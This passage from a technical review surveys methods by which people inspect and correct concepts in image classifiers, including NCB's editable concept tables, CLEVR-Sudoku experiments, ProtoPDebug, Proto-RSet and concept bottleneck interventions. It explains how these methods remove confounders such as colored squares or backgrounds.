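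$$z_i^j=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s_i^j\,(M^j)^\top}{\sqrt{D_B}}\right)M^j.$$

Here $s_i^j$ is the block before this step and $D_B$ is its length. The network is trained to reconstruct the images from these codes. Each block is a blend, not a single choice, so the code is continuous and two shades of purple can have slightly different mixtures.

The training doesn't determine which block belongs to which concept category. The NCB models had 8 blocks for CLEVR-Easy, a version of CLEVR where the model only has to recognize shape and color, and 16 for CLEVR. So several blocks can hold color, while others hold position or nothing useful.

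Once SysBinder has finished training, NCB collects the codes of all objects and drops the slots that only contain background. It then sorts the codes of each block into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points separated by sparser regions and doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. Each cluster becomes a concept. For every cluster, NCB stores the average code and several typical examples in a table,

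$$\mathcal R^j=\{(e_1^j,v_1),(e_2^j,v_2),\dots\},$$

where $e_l^j$ is a stored code and $v_l$ is the symbol of its cluster. To describe a new object, NCB finds the closest stored code in each block and copies its symbol:

$$c_i^j=v_{l^*},\qquad l^*=\arg\min_l\, d\big(e_l^j,z_i^j\big).$$

The distance $d$ is between the stored code and the new one. An object that took 2,048 numbers in the continuous code now takes at most 16 symbols, one per block. (The team also tried a majority vote among several close codes, which was no more accurate.)

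### Finding out what a symbol means

The symbols have no names at first. Each is identified only by a letter for its block and a number, such as H9, so a person has to work out which concept it stands for.

The simplest way to work out what a concept represents is to look at examples, either the stored ones or other images with the same symbol. In one model trained on CLEVR-Easy, the examples suggested that the second block held shapes and the eighth held colors. Each of these blocks also had one ambiguous concept, and two of the color concepts were purple.

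A user who wonders why an object is H5 and not H1 can compare the examples of both. If the examples don't show whether a concept stands for a color or a shape, a "what if" question can help. NCB replaces one block of the object's code with the code of an example from another concept, and the decoder draws the result. When the team replaced a shape block this way, the drawn object changed shape, but it kept its shape when the replacement came from an example of its own concept.

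The user can also check similarity by looking at the distances between stored codes. If the codes of purple and blue objects are mixed together, although a person sees two distinct colors, rearranging the table cannot separate them because the fault is in the continuous code. In such cases, the team suggests training the network further, for example with image pairs or corrected explanations.

Inspection takes time because NCB tends to split the data into many small groups. Most blocks had at most 20 concepts on CLEVR-Easy and at most 50 on CLEVR, but a few had far more. Some of the largest blocks encoded position, which varies continuously and has no natural clusters. Inspecting all 16 blocks of a CLEVR model could therefore mean looking at hundreds of groups of examples.

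### Merging, deleting and adding

The two purple concepts show how the edits work. The rows below are invented, with two numbers per code instead of the hundred or more in a real block:

| Row | Stored code | Looks like | Symbol before | Symbol after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | Purple | H9 | H9 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | Purple | H9 | H9 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.5) | Purple | H10 | H9 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.9) | Blue | H3 | H3 |

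To merge the concepts, the user replaces H10 with H9 wherever it occurs. The stored codes stay the same. A new purple object with the code (0.4, 0.6) is closest to row 3, so it would have been H10 before the edit and is H9 afterwards.

Deleting H10 has a different result because it removes row 3. The closest remaining code to (0.4, 0.6) is then row 4, so the purple object is described as blue. The lookup always returns the nearest remaining symbol, so a deletion moves objects to neighboring concepts instead of leaving them undescribed. This is harmless if the deleted row was a misplaced example, but deletion is a poor way to remove a duplicate.

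The team handles two kinds of deletion separately. If the user rejects every concept in a block, all objects get the same symbol there, so the block no longer distinguishes between them. If only one concept survives, the rejected ones share a single symbol, because otherwise every object would receive the surviving concept.

Adding a concept means storing new codes under a new symbol. The team tried this with position, which their models had split into many small clusters. A simulated user wanted only "left" and "right". The user could either merge the existing concepts into these two or replace the block's whole table with codes from chosen examples of each side. In a test on one model, both edits made it easy for a classifier to tell left from right. Replacing the table takes less inspection, since the user doesn't need to know what the old clusters meant. It works only because the continuous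 code already contained the position. If SysBinder had ignored a property, such as spots, no example could add it to the table.

Like the table edits of Colamonaco and colleagues, these edits need no gradient, but they can affect any component that uses the symbols. After the merge, a reasoning module with a rule about H10 will no longer receive that symbol, so it may need retraining or a matching edit.

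### How much information the symbols keep

To measure what the symbols preserve, the team trained decision trees to predict the properties of an object from its code, with one tree per concept category. These are the average accuracies over three runs:

| Labeled examples | CLEVR-Easy, continuous code | CLEVR-Easy, NCB | CLEVR, continuous code | CLEVR, NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.83 | 99.02 | 98.86 | 97.26 |
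| 200 | 99.20 | 98.50 | 97.61 | 96.80 |
| 50 | 91.13 | 95.87 | 93.25 | 94.67 |
| 20 | 64.88 | 94.22 | 79.11 | 88.57 |

With plenty of examples, the continuous code is slightly better. With 20, NCB is ahead by 29 points on CLEVR-Easy and 9 on CLEVR.

The score of 94.22% is close to the best possible. If the 20 examples are random and the eight colors equally common, a given color is missing from them with probability $(7/8)^{20}\approx 0.07$. A tree can't predict a color missing from its examples, so its expected accuracy on color is at most about 93%. Even with perfect accuracy on shape, its average over the two is at most about 96.5%.

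The comparison somewhat favors NCB, because a decision tree splits on one number at a time and, with 2,048 to choose from, can easily find one that separates 20 examples by chance. A classifier that compared whole blocks might have done better with the continuous code. Still, clustering helps, because it uses thousands of unlabeled objects to establish which differences are common before any labels are used.

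Cluster quality matters most when labels are scarce. With 20 labelled examples on CLEVR, replacing HDBSCAN with k-means lowered accuracy from 88.57% to 73.52%, but the two methods were equally accurate with 2,000. On CLEVR-Easy, storing only each cluster's average code, and not its examples, lowered accuracy from 94.22% to 90.50%.

Forming the symbols after training also helps. The team trained a version of SysBinder with a very low temperature from the start, which forces each block to choose a single learned vector. However many examples the tree had, accuracy was 22.92% on CLEVR-Easy and 36.46% on CLEVR, the same as random guessing averaged over the categories. Lowering the temperature in steps, as the iCSN does, worked better but reached only 54.61% with 20 examples on CLEVR-Easy.

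The alternative is to supply concept labels during training. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, labeled 1% of the CLEVR training images, or 700 scenes. Their network recognized size with 88.1% accuracy and shape with 71.4%, but color with 21.8%. Labeling 15% of the images raised color accuracy to 78.7%. With 1% labeled, the average accuracy over size, shape, color and material was about 66%, well below what NCB achieved with 20 labeled examples. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that finding concepts first and naming them later can save many labels. An advantage of training with labels is that every output has a known meaning from the start, so nobody has to inspect clusters.

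### Solving Sudoku with pictures

High accuracy on single properties may not be enough for a task that combines many of them. To test this, the team built CLEVR-Sudoku, a set of Sudoku puzzles in which images of CLEVR objects replace the digits. Which object stands for which digit changes from puzzle to puzzle. In one puzzle, every "1" might be a yellow sphere. Each puzzle comes with up to ten example images per digit. In Sudoku CLEVR-Easy, the digits differ in shape and color. In Sudoku CLEVR, they also differ in size and material.

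A decision tree learns the digits from the example images and then reads the images in the grid. An ordinary Sudoku program fills in the rest. The program finds the solution whenever all the digits are right, but a single wrong digit can make the puzzle unsolvable. A puzzle with 30 empty cells has 51 images to read, so if errors were independent, a 1% error rate would leave about 40% of these puzzles with at least one misread digit. Puzzles with more empty cells were easier because they contained fewer images to misread.

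With ten examples per digit, the program solved about 50% of the puzzles using NCB's concepts and about 61% using those of a concept module trained with full labels. These figures are averages over two datasets. NCB did better than the supervised module on Sudoku CLEVR-Easy (63.21% vs. 44.36%) but much worse on Sudoku CLEVR (38.24% vs. 77.71%). The program solved no puzzles when it used SysBinder's own choice of learned vectors as symbols, without the clustering.

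According to the team, the supervised module is weak because digits in the easier version have to share shapes and colors more often, so confusing two colors can make it misread several digits. NCB's extra concepts may reduce such errors, because a tree can use one block when another is wrong.

Tiwari and colleagues saw a similar effect when a rule learner worked from imperfect concepts. The learner found the rule "contains a yellow sphere" with labels for only 1% of the images. It needed labels for about a quarter of the images to find "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", and for 75% to find a rule about a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube.

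### Edits by a simulated person and by GPT-4

The team then edited the tables in two ways and ran the puzzles again. For one set of edits, GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, described the example objects of each concept, and a program used the descriptions to edit the tables. The program deleted any concept whose examples had no property in common, and merged any two concepts in a block whose examples all shared a property.

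The other source was a simulated person, implemented as a decision tree that predicted the true properties of objects from NCB's symbols. The program deleted the concepts that contributed little to the tree's predictions, but it never merged concepts. The tree learned from true labels, which gave it information that a person would have to judge by eye from examples.

The percentage of puzzles solved, by number of example images per digit:

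| Puzzles | Concepts | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku CLEVR-Easy | Supervised | 35.22 | 40.07 | 42.07 | 44.36 |
| | NCB, unedited | 6.13 | 47.30 | 54.95 | 63.21 |
| | NCB, GPT-4's edits | 34.61 | 48.25 | 54.31 | 61.83 |
| | NCB, simulated person's edits | 54.41 | 64.00 | 67.07 | 70.10 |
| Sudoku CLEVR | Supervised | 54.90 | 69.99 | 73.92 | 77.71 |
| | NCB, unedited | 0.01 | 12.36 | 26.62 | 38.24 |
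| | NCB, GPT-4's edits | 1.11 | 16.18 | 21.76 | 27.75 |
| | NCB, simulated person's edits | 3.23 | 36.19 | 44.80 | 48.97 |

The simulated person's edits helped in every setting. On Sudoku CLEVR-Easy, they added 48 points with one example per digit and 7 points with ten. The gain with one example was probably larger because a single example of each digit isn't enough for the tree to separate relevant symbols from irrelevant ones. The tree might distinguish a "3" from a "4" by where the two objects happened to be in their images. Deleting the position concepts prevents this, and the share of misread digits fell from 23.6% to 4.9%. With ten examples, the tree can already filter out most of the irrelevant symbols without edits.

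On Sudoku CLEVR, the gain was largest with three examples. With one example, the edited tables still mislabeled 42% of the digits, so the model could get hardly any puzzles right.

GPT-4's edits also helped when examples were scarce, by 28 points in the best case. With five or ten examples they hurt, though on Sudoku CLEVR-Easy the loss was just over a point. On Sudoku CLEVR with ten examples, the loss exceeded ten points, and the share of misread digits rose from 4.5% to 7.2%. The team traces this to inconsistent descriptions, which caused too many concepts to be removed or merged.

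Under these rules, one wrong description could make the program delete a good concept. GPT-4 described up to 25 objects of a concept at once. If it named the relevant property correctly 98% of the time, all 25 descriptions would agree in only about 60% of cases. Merging could also lose useful distinctions. If a block contained the concepts "small red" and "small blue", both would share "small", and merging them would remove the difference in color. A newer model might describe the objects more accurately, and requiring only a majority of examples to agree would make the procedure more tolerant of errors.

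### Editing can't repair a bad code

Results varied widely between the three runs, which isn't visible in the averages. In a further test, the team used the similarity inspection to exclude models whose continuous codes seemed poor. The results of the individual runs can be calculated from the averages with and without this exclusion, and they match the published standard deviations exactly if the team dropped one run from each data set.

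With ten examples per digit, the three runs solved about 92%, 53% and 2% of the Sudoku CLEVR puzzles after the simulated person's edits. Excluding the 2% run raised the average from 48.97% to 72.68%, a larger gain than the edits had produced. Deletions in the table evidently couldn't fix that run's model.

On Sudoku CLEVR-Easy, the three runs solved about 97%, 69% and 44% of the puzzles. The run excluded after inspection was the middle one, not the worst, so the average barely changed. On the other data set, inspection did identify the failed model.

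### Two ways to stop a classifier from using gray

The Sudoku edits improve the concept module, but a user may also want to change how a classifier uses sound concepts, such as the confounder "gray" in CLEVR-Hans3. The team trained a neural reasoning module on NCB's symbols, using a simpler version of the data in which one object defines each class and the large cubes of class 1 have the confounder. Accuracy was 99.22% on the validation images and 79.29% on the test images. If the classifier made no errors on the other two classes, it recognized only about 38% of the class 1 test scenes.

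One remedy was the explanation penalty of Stammer and colleagues, which discouraged the classifier from relying on the concepts for gray. The other was to set the entries for gray to zero in the classifier's input, as if no object were gray, and retrain the classifier. Both reduced the effect of the confounder, and zeroing reduced it more. The team tried both remedies on only one model, so the size of the difference could vary on other models.

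The main reason is probably that training weighs a penalty against the classification error, which using gray still lowers. When the entries are set to zero, the classifier cannot respond to them. Training also takes less computation because it needs no derivatives of explanations.

Even after zeroing, a classifier could recognize gray by the absence of other colors, as it could under a penalty on "gray" alone. A gray cube now has no entry in the color block, while a blue cube still has one. The improvement in test accuracy suggests that the classifier did not rely fully on this difference. Merging all the colors of the block into one symbol would remove the difference, because gray and blue cubes would then have the same entry. Deleting the rows for gray from NCB's table would instead make the lookup give gray cubes the nearest remaining color, perhaps brown, and "brown" could become the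 new shortcut.

The user also has to find every entry that carries the information. The team examined a classifier for a related data set in which gray was part of the definition of class 1, "a large gray cube". The classifier's explanation contained one concept for "large", three for gray, and one that covered both gray and red objects. Forbidding only one of the four concepts that covered gray would leave three other ways to recognize it, and zeroing the mixed concept would also remove some information about red.

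(The same explanation contained no concept for "cube", so a person would read the rule as "a large gray object". The classifiers on this data set were more than 95% accurate, which gave little sign that the shape was missing.)

Removing a concept from the input is a problem when another class depends on it. Zeroing all the colors, like a global rule against color, would remove part of the definition of class 3, which is a blue sphere in these experiments. Zeroing only gray avoids this, but would cause the same problem if another class were defined by a gray cylinder.

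The user also cannot zero gray only in the scenes of class 1. The class of a new image is unknown, so the user could not tell whether to apply the edit. In training, the missing entry would reveal the class.

A penalty is more selective because its mask can apply to a single class. Another option is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and give each classifier its own version of the input. The input for class 1 would then leave out all colors, while the input for class 3 would include them all.

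## Removing unwanted concepts from part-prototype and bottleneck models

Most of the corrections described so far concerned computer-generated scenes in which the researchers had placed the confounder themselves. In photographs, a confounder can be a branch, a stretch of sea or lettering on an X-ray, and it may not have occurred to anyone before training. Part-prototype networks can reveal such features because they classify an image by comparing its pieces with pieces of training images. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) uses this property in a correction method called ProtoPDebug, in which a user looks through the pieces and marks the ones the network should forget.

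### How a part-prototype network decides

A part-prototype is a learned vector that matches a typical piece of a training image, such as a wing. The network, called ProtoPNet, first uses convolutional layers to turn the image into a small grid of feature vectors, one per region. It then compares each region's vector $q$ with each part-prototype $p$:

$$\mathrm{act}(p,q)=\log\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2+1}{\lVert p-q\rVert^2+\epsilon}.$$

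With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, as in these experiments, a perfect match gives an activation of 18.4. The activation falls to 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01 and to 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. For each part-prototype, the network keeps the highest activation anywhere in the image, so a wing counts the same wherever it appears. The score of a class is a weighted sum of these activations.

Each class has its own part-prototypes, two in these experiments. During training, one extra loss term pulls them toward regions found in images of their class, and another pushes them away from regions in images of other classes. Neither term distinguishes a bird from its background, so if every training image of the crested auklet contains a blue square, a part-prototype for blue squares satisfies both terms perfectly.

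In the original design, training periodically replaces each part-prototype with the closest piece of a training image, so the user can see exactly what it stands for. Bontempelli and colleagues switched this step off because it drew the part-prototypes toward the confounders. Their users therefore had to judge a part-prototype by the images that activated it most.

### Forgetting and remembering

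In each round of ProtoPDebug, the user reviews every part-prototype. For each one, the program shows the training images with the highest activation (five for birds, ten for X-rays) and highlights the matching region. If the region looks like a confounder to the user, the program cuts out the box that contains 95% of the activation and stores it as a forbidden concept, either for one class or for all. The user can also mark a good region as valid. The network then trains further, and the rounds continue until the user finds no more confounders.

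Two extra losses enforce the feedback. With $C$ classes, let $P^y$ be the part-prototypes of class $y$, $F_y$ its forbidden cut-outs and $V_y$ its valid ones:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\frac1C\sum_{y}\max_{p\in P^y,\;f\in F_y}\mathrm{act}(p,f),\qquad L_{\text{remember}}=-\frac1C\sum_{y}\min_{p\in P^y,\;v\in V_y}\mathrm{act}(p,v).$$

The forgetting loss penalizes the strongest match between a part-prototype and a forbidden cut-out. Once training has weakened that match, the loss penalizes the next strongest. The cut-outs stay in the forbidden set for all later rounds, so a part-prototype that drifts back toward the blue square is penalized again.

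The remembering loss strengthens the weakest match between a part-prototype and a valid cut-out. As written, it counts every pair, so if the user has approved a head and a wing for the same class, it has the awkward side effect of pulling the wing's part-prototype toward the head. The team did not use this loss in the bird experiments and used it only in the last round of the X-ray experiment.

### Three cut-outs against pixel masks

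The first test used five bird species from CUB, a standard collection of photographs of 200 species. The team added a colored square at a random position in every training image of three of these species, using a different color for each species. The test images had no squares.

The team gave ProtoPDebug three cut-outs, one for each square. Its test performance then matched that of a network trained on images without squares. The team compared it with IAIA-BL, an earlier method by Alina Barnett and colleagues that penalizes part-prototypes for activating on pixels marked as irrelevant. With masks for three images, IAIA-BL did no better than an uncorrected network. More masks helped, but even with masks for every training image, it performed worse than the network trained on images without squares. The team had chosen the strength of the IAIA-BL penalty by test performance, which should have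 favored that method.

The random positions explain much of the difference, because a pixel mask made for one image does not mark the square in another. A cut-out records what the square looks like, so one cut-out covers all the images of its class. This is also the easiest case for a cut-out, because the square always looks the same, whereas branches and waves vary. ProtoPDebug sometimes picked up water in this test, but it had not been told to avoid water.

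### New confounders after the old ones

To test with natural confounders, the team looked for species that the network recognized largely by their surroundings. They pasted birds onto the backgrounds of other species and used these images to compare a network trained on whole photographs with one trained on birds alone. They kept the 20 species with the largest gap between the two networks and corrected the five worst.

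Before any feedback, the network had part-prototypes for branches in two of these species and for sky in a third. After the user forbade them, it mostly avoided them but learned new confounders. In one species, a part-prototype for a chain replaced the branches. The user forbade the new confounders too, and after two rounds of corrections accepted all the part-prototypes.

This succession follows from the training objective. The classification loss rewards any feature that helps predict the species, while the forgetting loss penalizes only the features on the user's list. When one shortcut is penalized, the model learns to rely on the next most useful feature, which may belong to the bird or to another part of the scenery. The rounds end when the user stops seeing confounders, so the result also depends on how well the user can recognize them.

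The team measured the effect by calculating how much of the activation in the most strongly highlighted 5% of each activation map lay on relevant pixels. The reported average rose from 0.68 to 0.88, but the 0.68 covers only the first part-prototype of each species. With both part-prototypes included, the average rose from 0.72 to 0.88. The largest change was for one part-prototype of the green violetear, a hummingbird, which went from 0.27 to 0.90.

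Classification improved less, with the average F1 score rising from 0.56 to 0.62. F1 combines the share of a class's images that a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. (The results table lists the gain as 0.08, but its entries differ by 0.06.) Scores rose for four species and fell slightly for the cliff swallow, from 0.77 to 0.75.

The third test was detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The 7,390 negative and 250 positive training images came from different collections, so a model could tell them apart by lettering and other traces of how the X-rays were taken. The test images came from two further collections. The team forbade only obvious confounders, such as regions outside the body and parts of the arms, because recognizing subtler ones takes a radiologist. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over three rounds.

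If the score is the average over the two classes, a model that labeled all 1,744 test images as positive would score 0.26, and flipping a coin would score about 0.49. The uncorrected network also scored 0.26, which fits the team's remark that it called far too many images positive. The corrected network scored 0.54, so the corrections seem to have turned a useless classifier into one slightly better than chance. The part-prototypes ended up on the body instead of the margins, but that did not make them good signs of the disease.

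### Choosing another model instead of retraining

Retraining after each round of corrections is slow and does not guarantee that the network will adopt them. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) avoid retraining by preparing many good models in advance and letting the user choose among them. A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is close to the best possible. This set is far too large to compute for a whole neural network, so their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the convolutional layers and part-prototypes fixed and varies only the weights $w$ that determine how much each part-prototype counts toward each class.

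With everything else fixed, the loss $\ell$ has a single lowest point $w^*$ and is roughly bowl-shaped around it:

$$\ell(w)\approx \ell(w^*)+\tfrac12 (w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*).$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. All weights with a loss below a limit $\theta$ form an ellipsoid around $w^*$. In most of the experiments $\theta$ was 10% above the minimum. Each part-prototype may count only toward its own class, which keeps $H$ manageable. For 200 classes with ten part-prototypes each, $H$ shrinks from 640 gigabytes to 16 megabytes. (The paper's figures are eight times as large, apparently because they count bits.)

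To remove part-prototype $j$, the program looks for points in the ellipsoid where $w_j=0$. A standard calculation gives the smallest increase in loss that this requires:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{jj}}.$$

If this is more than the limit allows, the program tells the user that the removal is impossible. Otherwise the other weights shift to make up for the loss. In one example, removing a part-prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

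Computing the set took less than 20 minutes on photographs of birds, cars and dogs, and each removal took at most a few seconds. Test accuracy held steady or rose slightly when Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 randomly chosen part-prototypes.

However, the limit on the loss applies to the training data, which contain the confounder, so a shortcut that works perfectly in training could appear necessary. In a test on images of skin lesions, the team removed nine doubtful part-prototypes out of 21, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program blocked the removal of a tenth, which also seemed to be a confounder. When the team forced its removal, accuracy fell to 57.9%. This confirms that the model needed the part-prototype for these images, but it could still be a confounder, because removing a confounder that also occurs in the test images could cause the same drop.

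### The Proto-RSet user study

Donnelly and colleagues also tested the method with laypeople recruited online. They added colored squares to the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species and trained a network on them. The network had 1,509 part-prototypes, and the team judged 27 of these to be clearly about the squares. They asked participants to remove every part-prototype that focused entirely on a square. The team excluded 20 of the 51 participants who finished, because they had found almost none of the 27 or had removed more than two part-prototypes from images without squares.

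The remaining 31 participants removed an average of 81 part-prototypes each, three times as many as the team's own list contained, and took about 34 minutes. Proto-RSet needed 2.1 minutes of computing per person, even though it updated the model after each request. ProtoPDebug needed 94 minutes to process the same feedback once.

Accuracy on images without squares changed by an average of −0.5 points with Proto-RSet and +0.8 points with ProtoPDebug. ProtoPDebug's results varied much more, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet. Neither average shows much benefit from removing the confounders. This is unsurprising for Proto-RSet, because a part-prototype for orange squares hardly responds to an image without one, and the fixed layers cannot learn anything new about birds. Images with the square of the wrong species would have been a harder test, since the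 uncorrected network should misclassify many of them.

The team then used the feedback of one randomly chosen participant who had found all 27 and counted the remaining confounders. ProtoPDebug's model still had 21 part-prototypes that focused on squares (6.3% of the total), while Proto-RSet's had seven (0.5%). These percentages imply that ProtoPDebug's model had about 330 part-prototypes in use and Proto-RSet's about 1,400, so the counts are a fairer comparison than the percentages. Proto-RSet's seven remained because the participant had not marked them, and another click would have removed them. ProtoPDebug only penalizes a forbidden concept, so even marked ones can remain.

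### Splitting a part-prototype that mixes features

Removing a part-prototype is a poor remedy when it responds to two things and only one is unwanted. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lets the user split the part-prototype instead. Its method, YoursProtoP, extends PIP-Net, a later part-prototype network whose classes share part-prototypes. In PIP-Net, the activations of all the part-prototypes sum to one for each region of the image.

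The user sorts the pieces that activate a part-prototype into two groups, such as heads and wings. The program duplicates the part-prototype along with its weights, then trains only the two copies. It raises the first copy's activation on heads and the second copy's activation on wings. Because the total activation is fixed, raising one copy's activation lowers the other's. A third group of unrelated pieces keeps both copies from responding to everything.

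The program first searches for part-prototypes whose pieces form two tight clusters, so the user doesn't have to look through hundreds. Michalski and colleagues split the ten most mixed part-prototypes in a network trained on CUB. Purity, the share of a part-prototype's top pieces that show its most common bird part, rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

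In a study with 54 people, participants agreed that most of the selected part-prototypes were mixed (92% for birds, 86% for cars and 71% for pets). After the split, they rated 80% to 88% as more consistent. Users sorted the pieces similarly for birds and cars, but for pets they agreed only half the time, possibly because some part-prototypes combined more than two features.

None of these experiments involved a confounder. A natural next step would be to split a part-prototype for "wing or branch" and then forget the branch. No one has tested whether forgetting the branch would leave the wing prototype intact.

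### Correcting a case and correcting the model

Concept bottleneck models predict a layer of named concepts and then a label from those concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2020, also proposed letting people correct the predicted concepts. If the model has missed a lesion in an X-ray, a radiologist can set "lesion" to present, and the model recalculates the diagnosis. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that a good strategy for selecting which concepts to correct could reduce task error more than tenfold compared with the usual procedure, for the same number of corrections.

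Such an intervention changes one concept value for one case but leaves the model's weights the same, so the model can make the same mistake on the next X-ray. Users also cannot use an intervention to object to a shortcut. If a model classifies a scene by its gray cube and the cube really is gray, every concept value is correct and the user has nothing to change.

Even perfect corrections cannot fully make up for concepts missing from a model's list. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, studied this with pictures of two invented types of robot. When the model had all the relevant concepts, correcting them raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. In a second version, the training images and the concept list included only six of the ten foot shapes. With every listed concept corrected, the model classified 92% of the robots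 with familiar feet correctly, but only 77% of the others, whose feet the list could not represent.

Corrections can even lower accuracy. When the concept labels for training came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, correcting all the concepts lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues traced this to leakage, in which the exact probabilities in the concept layer carry extra information about the image. When they rounded the model's own probabilities to zero or one, which didn't change its judgment of whether each concept was present, accuracy fell by a similar amount. The predicted class had depended on differences such as that between 0.71 and 0.78, which any correction erases.

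### A memory of past corrections

In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) extended corrections made on one image to similar images. Their system stores each correction with the concept module's internal encoding of the image. For a new image, it finds the closest stored encoding and applies the matching correction only if the distance is below a threshold. They set the threshold as high as possible without lowering overall accuracy. The system can also use the stored encodings to flag likely mistakes for a person to check.

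Steinmann and colleagues simulated the corrections with true concept labels. They tested the system on birds and on handwritten digits, where the concept is the digit and the label is "even" or "odd". The table gives label accuracy on all test images and on those where the memory applied a correction:

| Data | Without memory | With memory | Fine-tuned model | Corrected images, before | Corrected images, after |
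|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, altered test images | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 5.0 | 88.7 |
| Digits, few nines in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 | 22.5 | 93.7 |
| Digits with color as a confounder | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 | 20.1 | 85.9 |

The memory mostly intervened on images the model had gotten wrong. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on the corrected images shows that it intervened on only about 5% of the birds, 4% of the digits in the second row and 10% of the colored digits.

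The memory suits a model with a few isolated weaknesses, such as errors on digits that look like the rare nines. On the colored digits, however, the model has learned to rely on color, so it can go wrong on any image where the color is misleading. Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, gained about 20 points there, three times as much as the memory did.

### Why a removed shortcut comes back

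Deleting an unwanted concept from a bottleneck model may not be enough, because other concepts may carry the same information. Suppose a user deletes "sea" from a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds that relies on it. Pictures with sea often contain a beach or a harbor as well. If "beach" has a correlation of $\rho$ with "sea" and is related to the label only through it, a linear classifier that switches to "beach" keeps a share $\rho^2$ of the variation in the label that "sea" explained. At $\rho=0.8$ that is 64%, and adding "harbor" and "lake" could recover more. The information can also leak through the values of seemingly unrelated concepts, since the exact value of "hooked beak" might vary with the background.

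Enouen and Galhotra (2025) observed this relapse in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*. Users removed background concepts from a model of this kind, and the team retrained it on the same images. "Water" then appeared among the model's most important concepts for waterbirds, and "bamboo" among those for landbirds.

Their method, CBDebug, changes the training data so that the unwanted concepts no longer predict the label. It first records how strongly each unwanted concept is active in each training image. It then makes a copy of the data in which the labels are randomly shuffled, so that label and background are unrelated. A small classifier learns to tell the original pairs of label and background from the shuffled ones, and its estimate $\eta$ that a pair comes from the shuffled copy gives the image's weight:

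$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, half of them waterbirds, with 90% of all birds on the expected background. There are 450 waterbirds on water and 50 on land. Shuffling the labels would give about 250 of each. A waterbird on water therefore gets a weight of 250/450, or about 0.56, and one on land gets 250/50, or 5. With these weights, both backgrounds count equally for waterbirds, and the background no longer helps predict the bird type.

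If the training data had no images of waterbirds on land, there would be none to give more weight to. CBDebug therefore also alters images with low weights, keeping their labels, by pasting in pieces that show unwanted concepts or blending in a picture of such a concept. For example, it may add bamboo to an image of a waterbird on water. The model then trains on the weighted and altered data.

### Results of removal and retraining

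Six graduate students in computer science marked the unwanted concepts in two kinds of model. One was PIP-Net. The other, Post-hoc CBM, scores how well an image matches phrases such as "hooked beak", and only its final layer is retrained. The data were the waterbirds and MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, where a shortcut does the most damage:

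| Treatment | PIP-Net, waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 | 52.4 | – | – |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net a little and hurt Post-hoc CBM badly. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because PIP-Net used 100 to 200 concepts and Post-hoc CBM only 10 to 30, so Post-hoc CBM had fewer remaining concepts to rely on. Ordinary retraining then undid most of PIP-Net's small gain, as one would expect if the shortcut returned through other concepts.

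CBDebug had the best score in every column of the table. However, the results for Post-hoc CBM on waterbirds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and weighting the images without altering them scored slightly higher in that setting, at 55.6%. The retrained model's top concepts for waterbirds were features of the animal, but they included "orange eyes" and "orange nape", which are not typical of waterbirds. These may be new spurious correlations in the data that are harder to notice than a beach.

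ProtoPDebug was very effective against colored squares but made no difference here, probably because a few cut-outs cannot represent every kind of water and woodland. However, it can forbid a concept for one class and allow it for another, whereas CBDebug treats a marked concept as irrelevant to the whole task. A user who wants to ban snow as a sign of wolves but keep it as a sign of winter would need the class-specific method.

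### Editing the weights directly

Retraining a large model for every correction can take hours. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead uses influence functions to estimate the result of retraining. These functions approximate what a model's weights would have been if its training data had been slightly different.

Suppose some training images have wrong concept labels. Let $\hat g$ be the weights of the trained concept module, $c_i$ the old labels of image $i$ and $\tilde c_i$ the corrected ones. The edited weights are

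$$\bar g=\hat g-H^{-1}\sum_{i}\Big(\nabla L(x_i,\tilde c_i)-\nabla L(x_i,c_i)\Big),$$

where the sum covers the corrected images. The difference between the gradients shows in which direction the new labels would pull the weights. As in Proto-RSet, $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, and its inverse makes the weights move further in directions where the loss is flat. A second step of the same kind adjusts the part that predicts the label, because its inputs have changed.

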